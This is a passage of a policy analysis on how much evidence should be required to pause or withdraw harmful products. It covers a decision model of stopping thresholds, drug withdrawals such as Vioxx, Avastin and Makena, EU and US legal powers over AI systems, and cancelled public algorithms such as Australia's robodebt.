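Let B = 1, H = 3 and T = 12. If stopping costs nothing, the organization should stop once the probability of harm exceeds 25%. The threshold rises to 50% if stopping costs 12, and to 75% if it costs 24. At a cost of 36, the threshold reaches 100%, so even certain harm would not justify stopping within the year.

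The Collingridge dilemma follows directly. If a system becomes more entrenched while researchers gather evidence, the stopping cost S rises along with the probability of harm p. An organization might start with a 40% probability of harm and a stopping cost of 12, then learn that the probability is 60% when the stopping cost has reached 24. It would be below the threshold for stopping both times, despite much stronger evidence of harm.

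The threshold also depends on how far ahead a manager looks. With a stopping cost of 24, a manager who looks two years ahead has a threshold of 50% instead of 75%. Someone who expects to change jobs within a year therefore has less reason to stop a harmful system than the organization does.

### Why stopping takes more evidence than refusing to start

Adoption has a cost of its own, A, which covers purchase, training and new procedures. Looking ahead over the same T months, an organization should adopt the system only if:

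p < (B − A/T) / (H + B)

With the same numbers and an adoption cost of 6, an organization should adopt the system only if the probability of harm is below 12.5%. If stopping costs 12, an organization that already has the system should keep it until the probability passes 50%. So if two hospitals read the same study and agree that the chance of harm is 30%, the one without the system should refuse it and the one with the system should keep it. The second hospital's decision doesn't depend on money already spent, because A no longer enters its calculation, so continued use of a doubtful practice is not proof of bias.

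The prospect of better information widens this gap. The economist Avinash Dixit explained why in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), using a model of a firm deciding when to enter or leave a market whose price moves unpredictably. Suppose production costs $1 a unit, entering costs $4 per unit of yearly output, leaving is free and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the price never changed, the firm would enter at any price above $1.10 and leave at any price below $1. If the price typically moves by about 10% a year, Dixit's equations give an entry price of about $1.47 and an exit price of about $0.77. The firm waits to enter until it is surer that the price will hold up, and once in the market it tolerates losses for a while because, if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the $4 again.

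Something similar happens with the AI system if the result of a decisive test is due in one month. The organization running the system can stop now at a cost of 12. If it waits, it gains 12 over the year if the system proves good, and loses 15 (one month's harm plus the cost of stopping) if the system proves harmful. Waiting is better unless the probability that the system is harmful exceeds 89%.

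An organization without the system can wait for the same test. Compared with waiting, adopting now yields 6 instead of 5 if the system is good, but loses 21 instead of nothing if it is harmful. The organization should therefore adopt now only if the probability of harm is below about 4.5%.

| Situation | Adopt if probability of harm is below | Stop if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting and stopping are free | 25% | 25% |
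| Adopting costs 6, stopping costs 12 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Same costs, with a decisive test due in a month | 4.5% | 89% |

Much of this reluctance to stop disappears if the organization can pause the system cheaply and restart it later. If pausing and restarting are free, the organization should switch the system off during the test whenever the probability of harm is above 25%. Keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready would make pausing and restarting cheaper for a real organization.

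### Who bears the harm, and who looks for it

The model assumes that the decision-maker bears the whole harm. In practice, much of it may fall on patients, job applicants or benefits claimants. If an organization bears only a third of the harm, it will act as though H were 1 instead of 3. Its threshold is 50% even when stopping is free, and 100% when stopping costs 12. More evidence will not make such an organization stop, but liability or a regulator with the power to decide in its place might. The cost of stopping can also fall on others. A developer that switches off a hosted AI model may barely notice the disruption to its customers, so it could stop too readily.

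The model also lets good months offset bad ones, but a year of useful work does not bring back a patient who died in the first month. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation that irreversible damage strengthens the case for holding back until more is known. This counts against leaving a system on during a test if it may be causing such damage. Some damage to the organization is also hard to undo. If staff forget how to do the work themselves, stopping becomes harder the longer the system runs.

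Finally, waiting makes sense in the model because a test result is coming, but in practice often nobody has arranged a test. An owner who would face lawsuits or lost sales after a bad result has a reason not to test, and without a test the estimated probability of harm stays below the threshold, where it began. Before adopting the system, the organization could guard against this by setting a date for the test and writing down which result would make it stop using the system.

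## Regulators' records of how much evidence it takes to force a withdrawal

An organization that would rather not test its own system may withdraw it only when an outside authority forces it to. Drug regulators have had that authority for decades, and their records show what evidence existed when a medicine left the market and how long the decision took. No regulator has a comparable record for AI, so the best guide there is what the laws allow.

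### The evidence behind 462 drug withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of suspected side effects. Liver damage was the most common reason, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. For each medicine, the paper records the best evidence of harm that existed before the year of the first withdrawal.

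| Best evidence of harm | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomized trials | 27 | 6% |
| Comparisons without randomization | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Animal studies or reasoning about mechanism | 56 | 12% |

A case report is a doctor's account of one patient or a few. Regulators and companies therefore withdrew most of these medicines on much weaker evidence than CAST provided against encainide and flecainide. The FDA did not force either of those two drugs off the market.

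The study includes only medicines that were withdrawn, so it doesn't show that a few case reports are usually enough. It leaves out medicines that stayed on sale despite equally worrying reports, and there were probably many of those. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier paper by the same team, cites a check on 63 suspected side effects that medical journals reported in 1997. Nobody had examined 52 of them in any further detail. The paper also notes that the criteria for withdrawing a drug are not well established.

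Case reports work best for rare and distinctive harms. If a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails soon after starting a new drug, there may be few other explanations, whereas a 70-year-old's heart attack has many possible causes. The share of withdrawn products whose withdrawal relied on case reports fell from 85% for those launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last figure covers only 26 products.

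The median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, with no consistent improvement since. The three-year figure may understate the delay for newer drugs. A drug launched in 2000 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn by 2013, so the longest delays for recent drugs are missing. Doctors did report side effects sooner after launch than they used to, but this did not lead to quicker decisions. In the earlier study, which covered 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, 47% of those launched after 1950 were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death.

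Countries often reached different decisions. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The researchers did not know where each product had been approved, so some of the 179 may have been on sale in only one country. In other cases, regulators clearly disagreed. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States kept it and asked doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. African countries withdrew far fewer products than others did, probably because many lacked the staff and systems to track side effects.

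### Rofecoxib and the wait for a better trial

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused a common kind of harm that case reports could not reveal. The FDA approved it in May 1999, partly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without an apparent increase in heart attacks or strokes.

Merck then compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis that ended in March 2000. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients in that much pain would have dropped out of one. So the result could mean that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected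 it, and the second explanation prevailed.

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and consulted its advisers in February 2001. In April 2002 it approved a new label that described the difference in heart risk and advised against long-term use of the highest dose. Meanwhile Merck was running a trial called APPROVe to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. According to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial had 2,587 participants and a placebo group. Its safety board stopped it in September 2004 because heart attacks and strokes were more common on the drug, with the difference appearing after 18 months. On September 28, more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results, Merck told the agency it would withdraw rofecoxib worldwide.

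Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in November 2004 that the discovery of rofecoxib's heart risk resulted from the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. But a few weeks later, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) argued that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier. It combined the randomized trials in the order in which they had finished. The trials finished by the end of 2000 already showed that patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Other studies suggested that naproxen protected the heart only slightly, too little to explain the VIGOR trial's results.

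The end of 2000 may be too early. The estimate depended on 52 heart attacks, and in the trials that compared the drug with a placebo, the increase in cardiovascular events and deaths could still have been due to chance. By April 2002 the increase in those trials was 39%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 80%. That was enough to justify suspending sales while APPROVe continued, especially since patients had other painkillers, but the FDA changed the label instead.

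Ordinary safety monitoring would not have settled the matter. The World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects received its first report of a heart attack on rofecoxib in late 2003, and the reports did not pass the database's usual alarm level until the quarter after the withdrawal. Patient records might have done better. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records to compare each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier. This comparison showed a clear link within two years of launch. But sales of a new drug usually rise, so patients are more likely to be taking it later than earlier even if it does no harm, which could have inflated the early result. A second method,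 which compared patients with others at the same date, took three years to show a link and put the added risk over the whole period at only 18%.

US law formally favors the FDA. Once the agency has brought new evidence against a drug with an ordinary approval, the company has to show at a withdrawal hearing that the drug is safe and effective. The health secretary can suspend an approval before any hearing if the drug is an "imminent hazard", but secretaries have rarely used that power. The standard example is the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. No hearing on rofecoxib took place, so Merck never had to meet that burden of proof. In practice, the people who suspected harm had to wait for a trial that proved it.

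### Bevacizumab, Makena and approval with a condition attached

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease early, based on a surrogate outcome, if the company agrees to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the company in advance. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval without showing that the drug does harm.

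In February 2008, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Genentech's cancer drug bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, although its outside advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) explains the FDA cancer office's reasoning. In the original trial, adding the drug to chemotherapy increased the median time before patients' cancer grew or they died by 5.5 months, but did not significantly lengthen their lives. The agency accepted the delay as a surrogate because it was so large, on condition that two other trials confirmed it.

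Both trials found a smaller delay, between 0.9 and 2.9 months depending on the chemotherapy, and neither found longer survival. Patients on the drug had more severe side effects, and between 0.8% and 1.2% of those in the breast cancer trials died because of it. Pazdur suggests that the first trial may have overstated the benefit because the investigators stopped it early, after 65% of the planned events. Early results vary more than final ones, so a trial stopped when its results look unusually good will tend to exaggerate the benefit.

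The drug still slowed the cancer by a statistically significant amount in all three trials. The FDA withdrew it because it judged the benefit too small to outweigh the harm. Many patients disagreed, and some told the agency that the drug had worked for them. Pazdur accepted that a few might have benefited, but nobody could identify such patients in advance.

The advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove bevacizumab's breast cancer approval, and the FDA proposed doing so in December. Genentech asked for a hearing, which took place in June 2011 and ended in a 6–0 vote against the drug. The commissioner revoked the approval on November 18, 2011, sixteen months after the first vote. According to The ASCO Post's *FDA Commissioner Announces Decision on Bevacizumab*, she concluded that nobody had shown the drug to be safe and effective for breast cancer. Revoking an approval on that basis requires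 less evidence than proving a drug unsafe. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for several other cancers.

The hearing on Avastin's breast cancer indication was the first of its kind that the FDA had completed, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. The presiding official said that it had taken "tremendous resources and time" and that any new route to early approval should come with a shorter route to withdrawal, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin’s Legacy May Be Quicker Withdrawal Process For New Approval Pathways* (2011). In Pink Sheet's *Lessons From Avastin*, Pazdur called for approval to be "easy on, easy off".

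Makena took longer. The FDA approved this hormone injection in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. A trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, but it was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier. In 2019, the confirmatory trial, which was nearly four times as large, found no effect on early births or the babies' health.

The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the drug's owner, now Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant the request, and the hearing began fourteen months after that. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes the arguments. Covis agreed that the larger trial had not confirmed a benefit. It attributed this to the participants, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, who had a lower risk of early birth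 than those in the first trial. It pointed to a group of 87 high-risk women in whom the drug seemed to help, by a measure chosen after the trial was over. It proposed narrowing the label and keeping Makena on sale during further research. It said withdrawal would leave women from minority communities without any treatment and drive some patients to pharmacies that mix their own versions.

The FDA's staff answered that they had looked for groups who benefited and found none. On the question of whether the evidence showed that Makena worked, 13 of the 15 advisers voted no, one voted yes and one abstained. The adviser who abstained said that one could not say the drug was ineffective either. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician on the panel, agreed that no study could ever prove a drug had no effect, but she voted no. After two conflicting trials, she said, "we're basically back to square zero."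 Under this rule, a drug in that position could not keep its approval because it would not be approved as a new product.

The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new trial. They disagreed about whether withdrawal would make such a trial easier. The patient representative said that if Makena were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than accept random assignment. Another adviser feared that withdrawal would scare volunteers away.

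The withdrawal of Makena and eight applications for generic versions took effect on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). This was thirty months after the proposal and about four years after the failed trial. Fortune (2023) reported that Covis had repeatedly tried to keep the drug on the market while it did more studies. Covis could keep selling the drug for most of that time, so it had little reason to hurry.

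Congress shortened the process in a law enacted on December 29, 2022, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also replaced the long public hearing with a simpler procedure. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal, and the public can comment on the proposal. The agency first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, proposing withdrawal in July 2023 and deciding in February 2024. That took about seven months, compared with thirty for Makena, though one case can't show how much time the law saves.

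### Evidence for bringing a practice back

Covis's 87 women are an example of what Prasad and Ioannidis call "practice resuscitation". Supporters of a contradicted treatment rarely produce a better trial. More often they produce a favorable result in a subgroup or on a less important outcome. After COURAGE found that stents did not prevent deaths or heart attacks in stable patients, the FAME 2 trial reported in 2012 that stents reduced the need for later procedures in patients chosen with a pressure test, but it found no difference in deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Doctors had to place about ten stents to avoid one later procedure, compared with twelve in COURAGE, so the two trials had similar results on this outcome.

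Prasad and Ioannidis propose that evidence for reviving a contradicted practice should use outcomes and comparison groups at least as rigorous as those in the study that contradicted it. Under their proposal, insurers could restrict payment and regulators could restrict or revoke approval until such evidence exists.

The rule would have immediately excluded the evidence from the 87 women. It is harder to apply to hormone therapy, where the case for treating younger women also came from subgroups. Applied strictly, it would have kept the original warnings in place until someone repeated the Women's Health Initiative in women around 50, a trial that would take many years and that nobody may ever fund. The rule works well when the contrary study tested the right people, but it can prolong a mistake when the study did not.

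For AI, the rule would mean that a developer who wants to bring back a withdrawn system has to show that it passes at least the kind of test it failed. If a hospital had found that patients did worse with a diagnostic model, the developer would have to show that patients no longer did worse with the repaired version, not just that it scored higher on a benchmark.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act gives companies and authorities several ways to stop an AI system. Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if nobody has proved that the system has hurt anyone. The provider must also tell its customers.

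Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must investigate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include a national ban. Other countries and the European Commission then have three months to object, and the measure stands if nobody does. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

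Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". To require measures that reduce a risk, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, based on its own evaluation of the model. The article sets no such test for a recall, which gives the Commission considerable freedom but also gives a provider much to dispute in court. The article also sets no deadline and has no separate procedure for an interim suspension. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

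The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 79 also began to apply in August 2026. The obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 20, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and member governments have backed postponing them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Until those obligations apply, a national authority that investigates a hiring system under Article 79 will find few rules that the system could have broken, unless the system uses a practice that the Act has banned since February 2025.

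The Act is also weakest for the systems that people already depend on. High-risk systems that are on the market before the obligations start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but they have until August 2030. A company could therefore keep an old and harmful system outside the rules by not changing its design significantly.

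### American orders and bills

No US agency has a general power to withdraw an AI model. The nearest thing is the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 it won a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

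The FTC issued these orders because Everalbum had kept photos it had promised to delete and WW had collected data illegally. The orders took away what the companies had gained from the data and had little to do with whether the models worked or did harm. A harmful model trained on lawfully collected data would give the agency no such grounds.

The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a safety withdrawal. Between 2012 and 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The errors were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid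 the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC never had to prove this in court, because Rite Aid settled in December 2023. The company accepted a five-year ban and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. It had already stopped using the system about three years earlier, so the ban only kept it from resuming.

A later administration can also undo such orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool with a feature for generating customer reviews, after the White House directed the agency in a policy plan to reexamine earlier AI cases.

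Regulators generally lack the power to force the withdrawal of deployed AI, except in medical devices. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to immediately stop distributing it. The company gets a hearing within ten days, after which the agency can order a recall.

State lawmakers have mostly chosen to require transparency. California's SB 53, from 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not allow the state to block a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, except for copies outside their control.

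Two proposals in Washington would place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems until they took part in a federal testing program. A developer that deployed anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The government would have to show only that the developer had not cooperated, not that the system was dangerous.

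The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft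 AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

Anthropic described these as sensible policies that it had promoted since June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would also override some state AI laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill.

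The figures of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in California's SB 53, which define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report. Under Anthropic's draft, they would determine when the government may act at all, which is a much more demanding use. Drug law also has a test of imminent danger, but it applies only to suspending a drug before the hearing, and the FDA can withdraw a drug permanently without meeting it.

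| Power | Who must show what | Standard | Speed | Interim suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary drug approval | FDA brings new evidence; the company must then show that the drug is safe and effective | Benefits outweigh risks | No fixed limit | Yes, for an imminent hazard |
| FDA, accelerated approval | The company must confirm the benefit | A failed trial is enough | About seven months in the first case under the 2022 law | Yes, for an imminent hazard |
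| FDA, medical devices, including AI | FDA must show danger | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Hearing within 10 days of the order | Yes, before the hearing |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority must show a risk and a broken rule | Sufficient reason to investigate, then a finding | At most 15 working days to comply | Yes, if the operator does not act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission must justify its request | "Necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | No separate procedure |
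| FTC | FTC must show an unfair or deceptive practice | For unfairness, substantial injury that benefits don't outweigh | Often years | Yes, if a court grants an injunction |
| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developer must take part in testing | Cooperation | Before deployment | Deployment waits until the developer complies |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Government must convince a judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Only if a judge agrees |

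### The case for a low threshold

One argument for a low threshold is that the supplier usually controls the evidence. Merck ran the trials of rofecoxib, and an AI developer holds the usage records and test results for its model. A supplier has a reason to run tests if it must prove safety or benefit, but a reason not to look for harm if the government must prove harm before it can act.

Delay also benefits the seller. Covis had at least three years of sales between the failed trial and the withdrawal. A suspension reverses the incentive, because a company whose product is off the market wants a decision as soon as possible.

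A high threshold also excludes harms that may be large in total. Rofecoxib may have injured far more than 50 people, but its victims were scattered among millions of users, and no one could have said in 2001 that any particular injury was imminent. A hiring model that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, or a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice than people would find elsewhere, would be even further from meeting the test in Anthropic's draft, because neither involves a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The new power would not cover them, though other laws might.

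Regulators who acted on weak evidence have sometimes been right. New Zealand removed the asthma drug fenoterol from the market, and deaths from asthma then fell markedly. Acting early can also keep a harmful practice from becoming entrenched. Prasad and Ioannidis describe a stent for narrowed brain arteries, which the FDA allowed in 2005 on limited evidence. Medicare agreed to pay for it only within a randomized trial. The results, reported in 2011, showed that 14.7% of patients given the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given medical treatment alone. Only a few hundred Americans had received the stent by then, so there was little established practice to reverse.

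### The case for a high threshold

A low threshold produces many false alarms, because most products are not seriously harmful. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 do serious harm. Its test detects 80% of the harmful systems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test will flag 16 harmful systems and 49 harmless ones, so about three out of four alarms will be false. Withdrawing every flagged system would deprive many people of something useful.

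A mistaken withdrawal can be hard to correct. The boxed warnings on menopause hormones lasted more than 20 years, and a company may not pay to revive a product that the public has learned to fear. Organizations that have reorganized their work around a hosted AI model have the most to lose from its withdrawal, and by the formula for the stopping threshold, they may be right to demand strong evidence.

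Requiring a government to convince a judge also protects against political abuse, since a government that can switch off a company's main product on a vague suspicion can use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. This is a good argument for involving a court, but it doesn't explain why the court should have to find a risk of mass casualties. A judge could apply the FDA's test for medical devices just as well.

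### Different thresholds for pausing and withdrawing

Much of this disagreement disappears if temporary suspension and permanent withdrawal have different thresholds. In the example above, the regulator could suspend the 65 flagged systems and run a second, independent test of the same quality. About 13 of the harmful systems would fail again, but only two or three of the harmless ones would. The other 46 or so harmless systems would return after a short interruption, along with about three harmful ones.

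A short pause can require little evidence if users have something to fall back on. Reasonable suspicion of serious harm should be enough, as long as there is a deadline for the test and a quick appeal to a court. The supplier should have to produce the evidence, since it is best placed to do so. Permanent withdrawal should require more evidence, but not proof of imminent catastrophe. A fair standard is that the product has failed a test its supplier accepted in advance, as happened with Genentech and Covis. The law on medical devices already comes close to this arrangement, and Article 79 includes parts of it.

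A pause is less effective for an open-weight model because downloaded copies keep running during the test. Most of the protection for these models has to come before release, when the developer can still hold the model back and waiting does the least harm.

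## Case studies of algorithms that organizations abandoned

Governments and companies have abandoned dozens of harmful algorithms, often without a regulator like the FDA forcing them to. Two research teams have collected such cases. Many of the systems are far simpler than a modern AI model, and some are just fixed rules written into software. But people's benefits, grades or liberty depended on them, and someone had to decide to stop using them.

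### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers asked experts in those countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law and 12 were in welfare, mainly for detecting benefits fraud.

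As far as the team could tell, public bodies had banned 18 of these before using them, dropped 3 during development and dropped 9 after a pilot. The other 31 were already in use when they were cancelled. Of these, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge, so at least four were in both groups.

The team also recorded what influenced each of the 61 decisions. Many systems had several factors.

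| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticized it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Officials had problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
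| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The 19 cases of legal action include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it). The team found only ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in the tenth the system ended before a judge could review it.

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason, so half of the decisions resembled a medical reversal. But officials may find it easier to admit that a system did not work than that it discriminated. If so, the count of 31 for effectiveness is too high and the count of 13 for discrimination is too low.

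The list can't show which of these factors makes cancellation more likely, because it includes only cancelled systems. Journalists may have criticized just as many systems that are still running.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns. In 24 of them, the organization abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16, the algorithm was still in use. They built a timeline for each case from news reports, court documents and social media posts, then sorted the events into six phases.

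In the "discovery" phase, the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh, for example, tested predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Critics then gather evidence in the "diagnosis" phase. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the patients' care. The "dissemination" phase brings the evidence to a wider audience. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

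In the "dialogue" phase, the owner responds, often by denying the problem. When a user posted harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation. In the "decision" phase, the owner chooses to repair the algorithm, leave it alone or abandon it. The "death" phase covers what happens afterward, including any attempt to make up for past harm. The phases can overlap, repeat or be missing, and the team presents them as a description rather than a plan for campaigners.

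By comparing algorithms that fell within days with those that lasted for years, the team identified seven factors.

| Factor | Made abandonment easier or faster | Made it harder or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets the algorithm | Consumers use it themselves | An organization uses it on people who may not know |
| The owner's reason for using it | Public, so critics can argue against it | Hidden or vague |
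| Dependencies | It stands alone, like most chatbots | Other systems and procedures rely on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces it before use | People find out months or years later |
| Access for auditors | Outsiders can test it | Only the owner's staff can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press covers it or a post goes viral | Complaints stay private |
| Law and oversight | A rule bans that kind of algorithm | Lawyers must apply older laws in court |

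Cases that went through courts or enforcement agencies were slow and expensive. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Johnson and colleagues conclude that explicit bans take far less time than lawsuits. Their comparison may understate the effort behind a ban, since Redden and colleagues found that years of campaigning preceded the bans in American cities.

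Part of the delay probably comes from which cases reach court. Owners who are willing to stop don't need a court order, so courts mostly hear cases against owners who refuse. Comparing court cases with voluntary ones therefore doesn't show that lawsuits slow withdrawal.

Both studies also depend on what became public. Press coverage puts pressure on a system's owner, but it also makes the case easier for researchers to find. Suppose public bodies cancelled 200 systems, 20 of them after critical coverage. If researchers find 18 of those 20 but only 14 of the other 180, press coverage will appear in 56% of their cases, even though it was involved in only 10% of all cancellations. Redden and colleagues found press coverage in 55% of their cases involving systems in use, and nobody knows how much of that share is due to covered cases being easier to find.

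Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because enough had been written about them, so 24 out of 40 does not measure how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it. Public statements may leave out other motives, such as cost or pressure from shareholders.

### Robodebt, 2014 to 2019

Timelines of individual cases show more about what led the people in charge to act. Australia bases unemployment benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Under the scheme known as robodebt, the government compared past payments with tax records. These often gave only a yearly income, which the government spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had no income and rightly claimed benefits.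 Unless they could prove otherwise, the government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, government lawyers first warned in late 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. Officials went ahead with a small version in 2015 and an online one in 2016.

By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and a campaign called Not My Debt was collecting people's stories. In March a tribunal member ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so the ruling had no effect on other people's debts. In April the national ombudsman asked for clearer letters and better support. In June a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but ministers, who were counting on large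 savings, kept it running.

Victoria Legal Aid brought the first Federal Court challenge on behalf of a client in February 2019. The government then cancelled the client's debt, which threatened to end the case before a judge could rule. A second client sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior lawyer, advised that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. The government stopped raising such debts on November 19, and eight days later it agreed to a court order declaring the second client's debt invalid.

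The scheme ended five years after the first legal warning but only nine months after the first court challenge, so most of the delay came before anyone sued.

The government had plenty of evidence that individual debts were wrong, but it could treat each as a separate mistake and correct it when somebody complained. The legal objection was harder to handle case by case because it applied to every debt based on averaging.

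### Arkansas home care, 2016 to 2018

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, to pay carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to decide how many hours of help to grant. That January, the state began making the decision with an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people by the answers to a long questionnaire into groups, each with a set number of hours.

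Many people with severe disabilities lost hours of care. One beneficiary wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had been cut.

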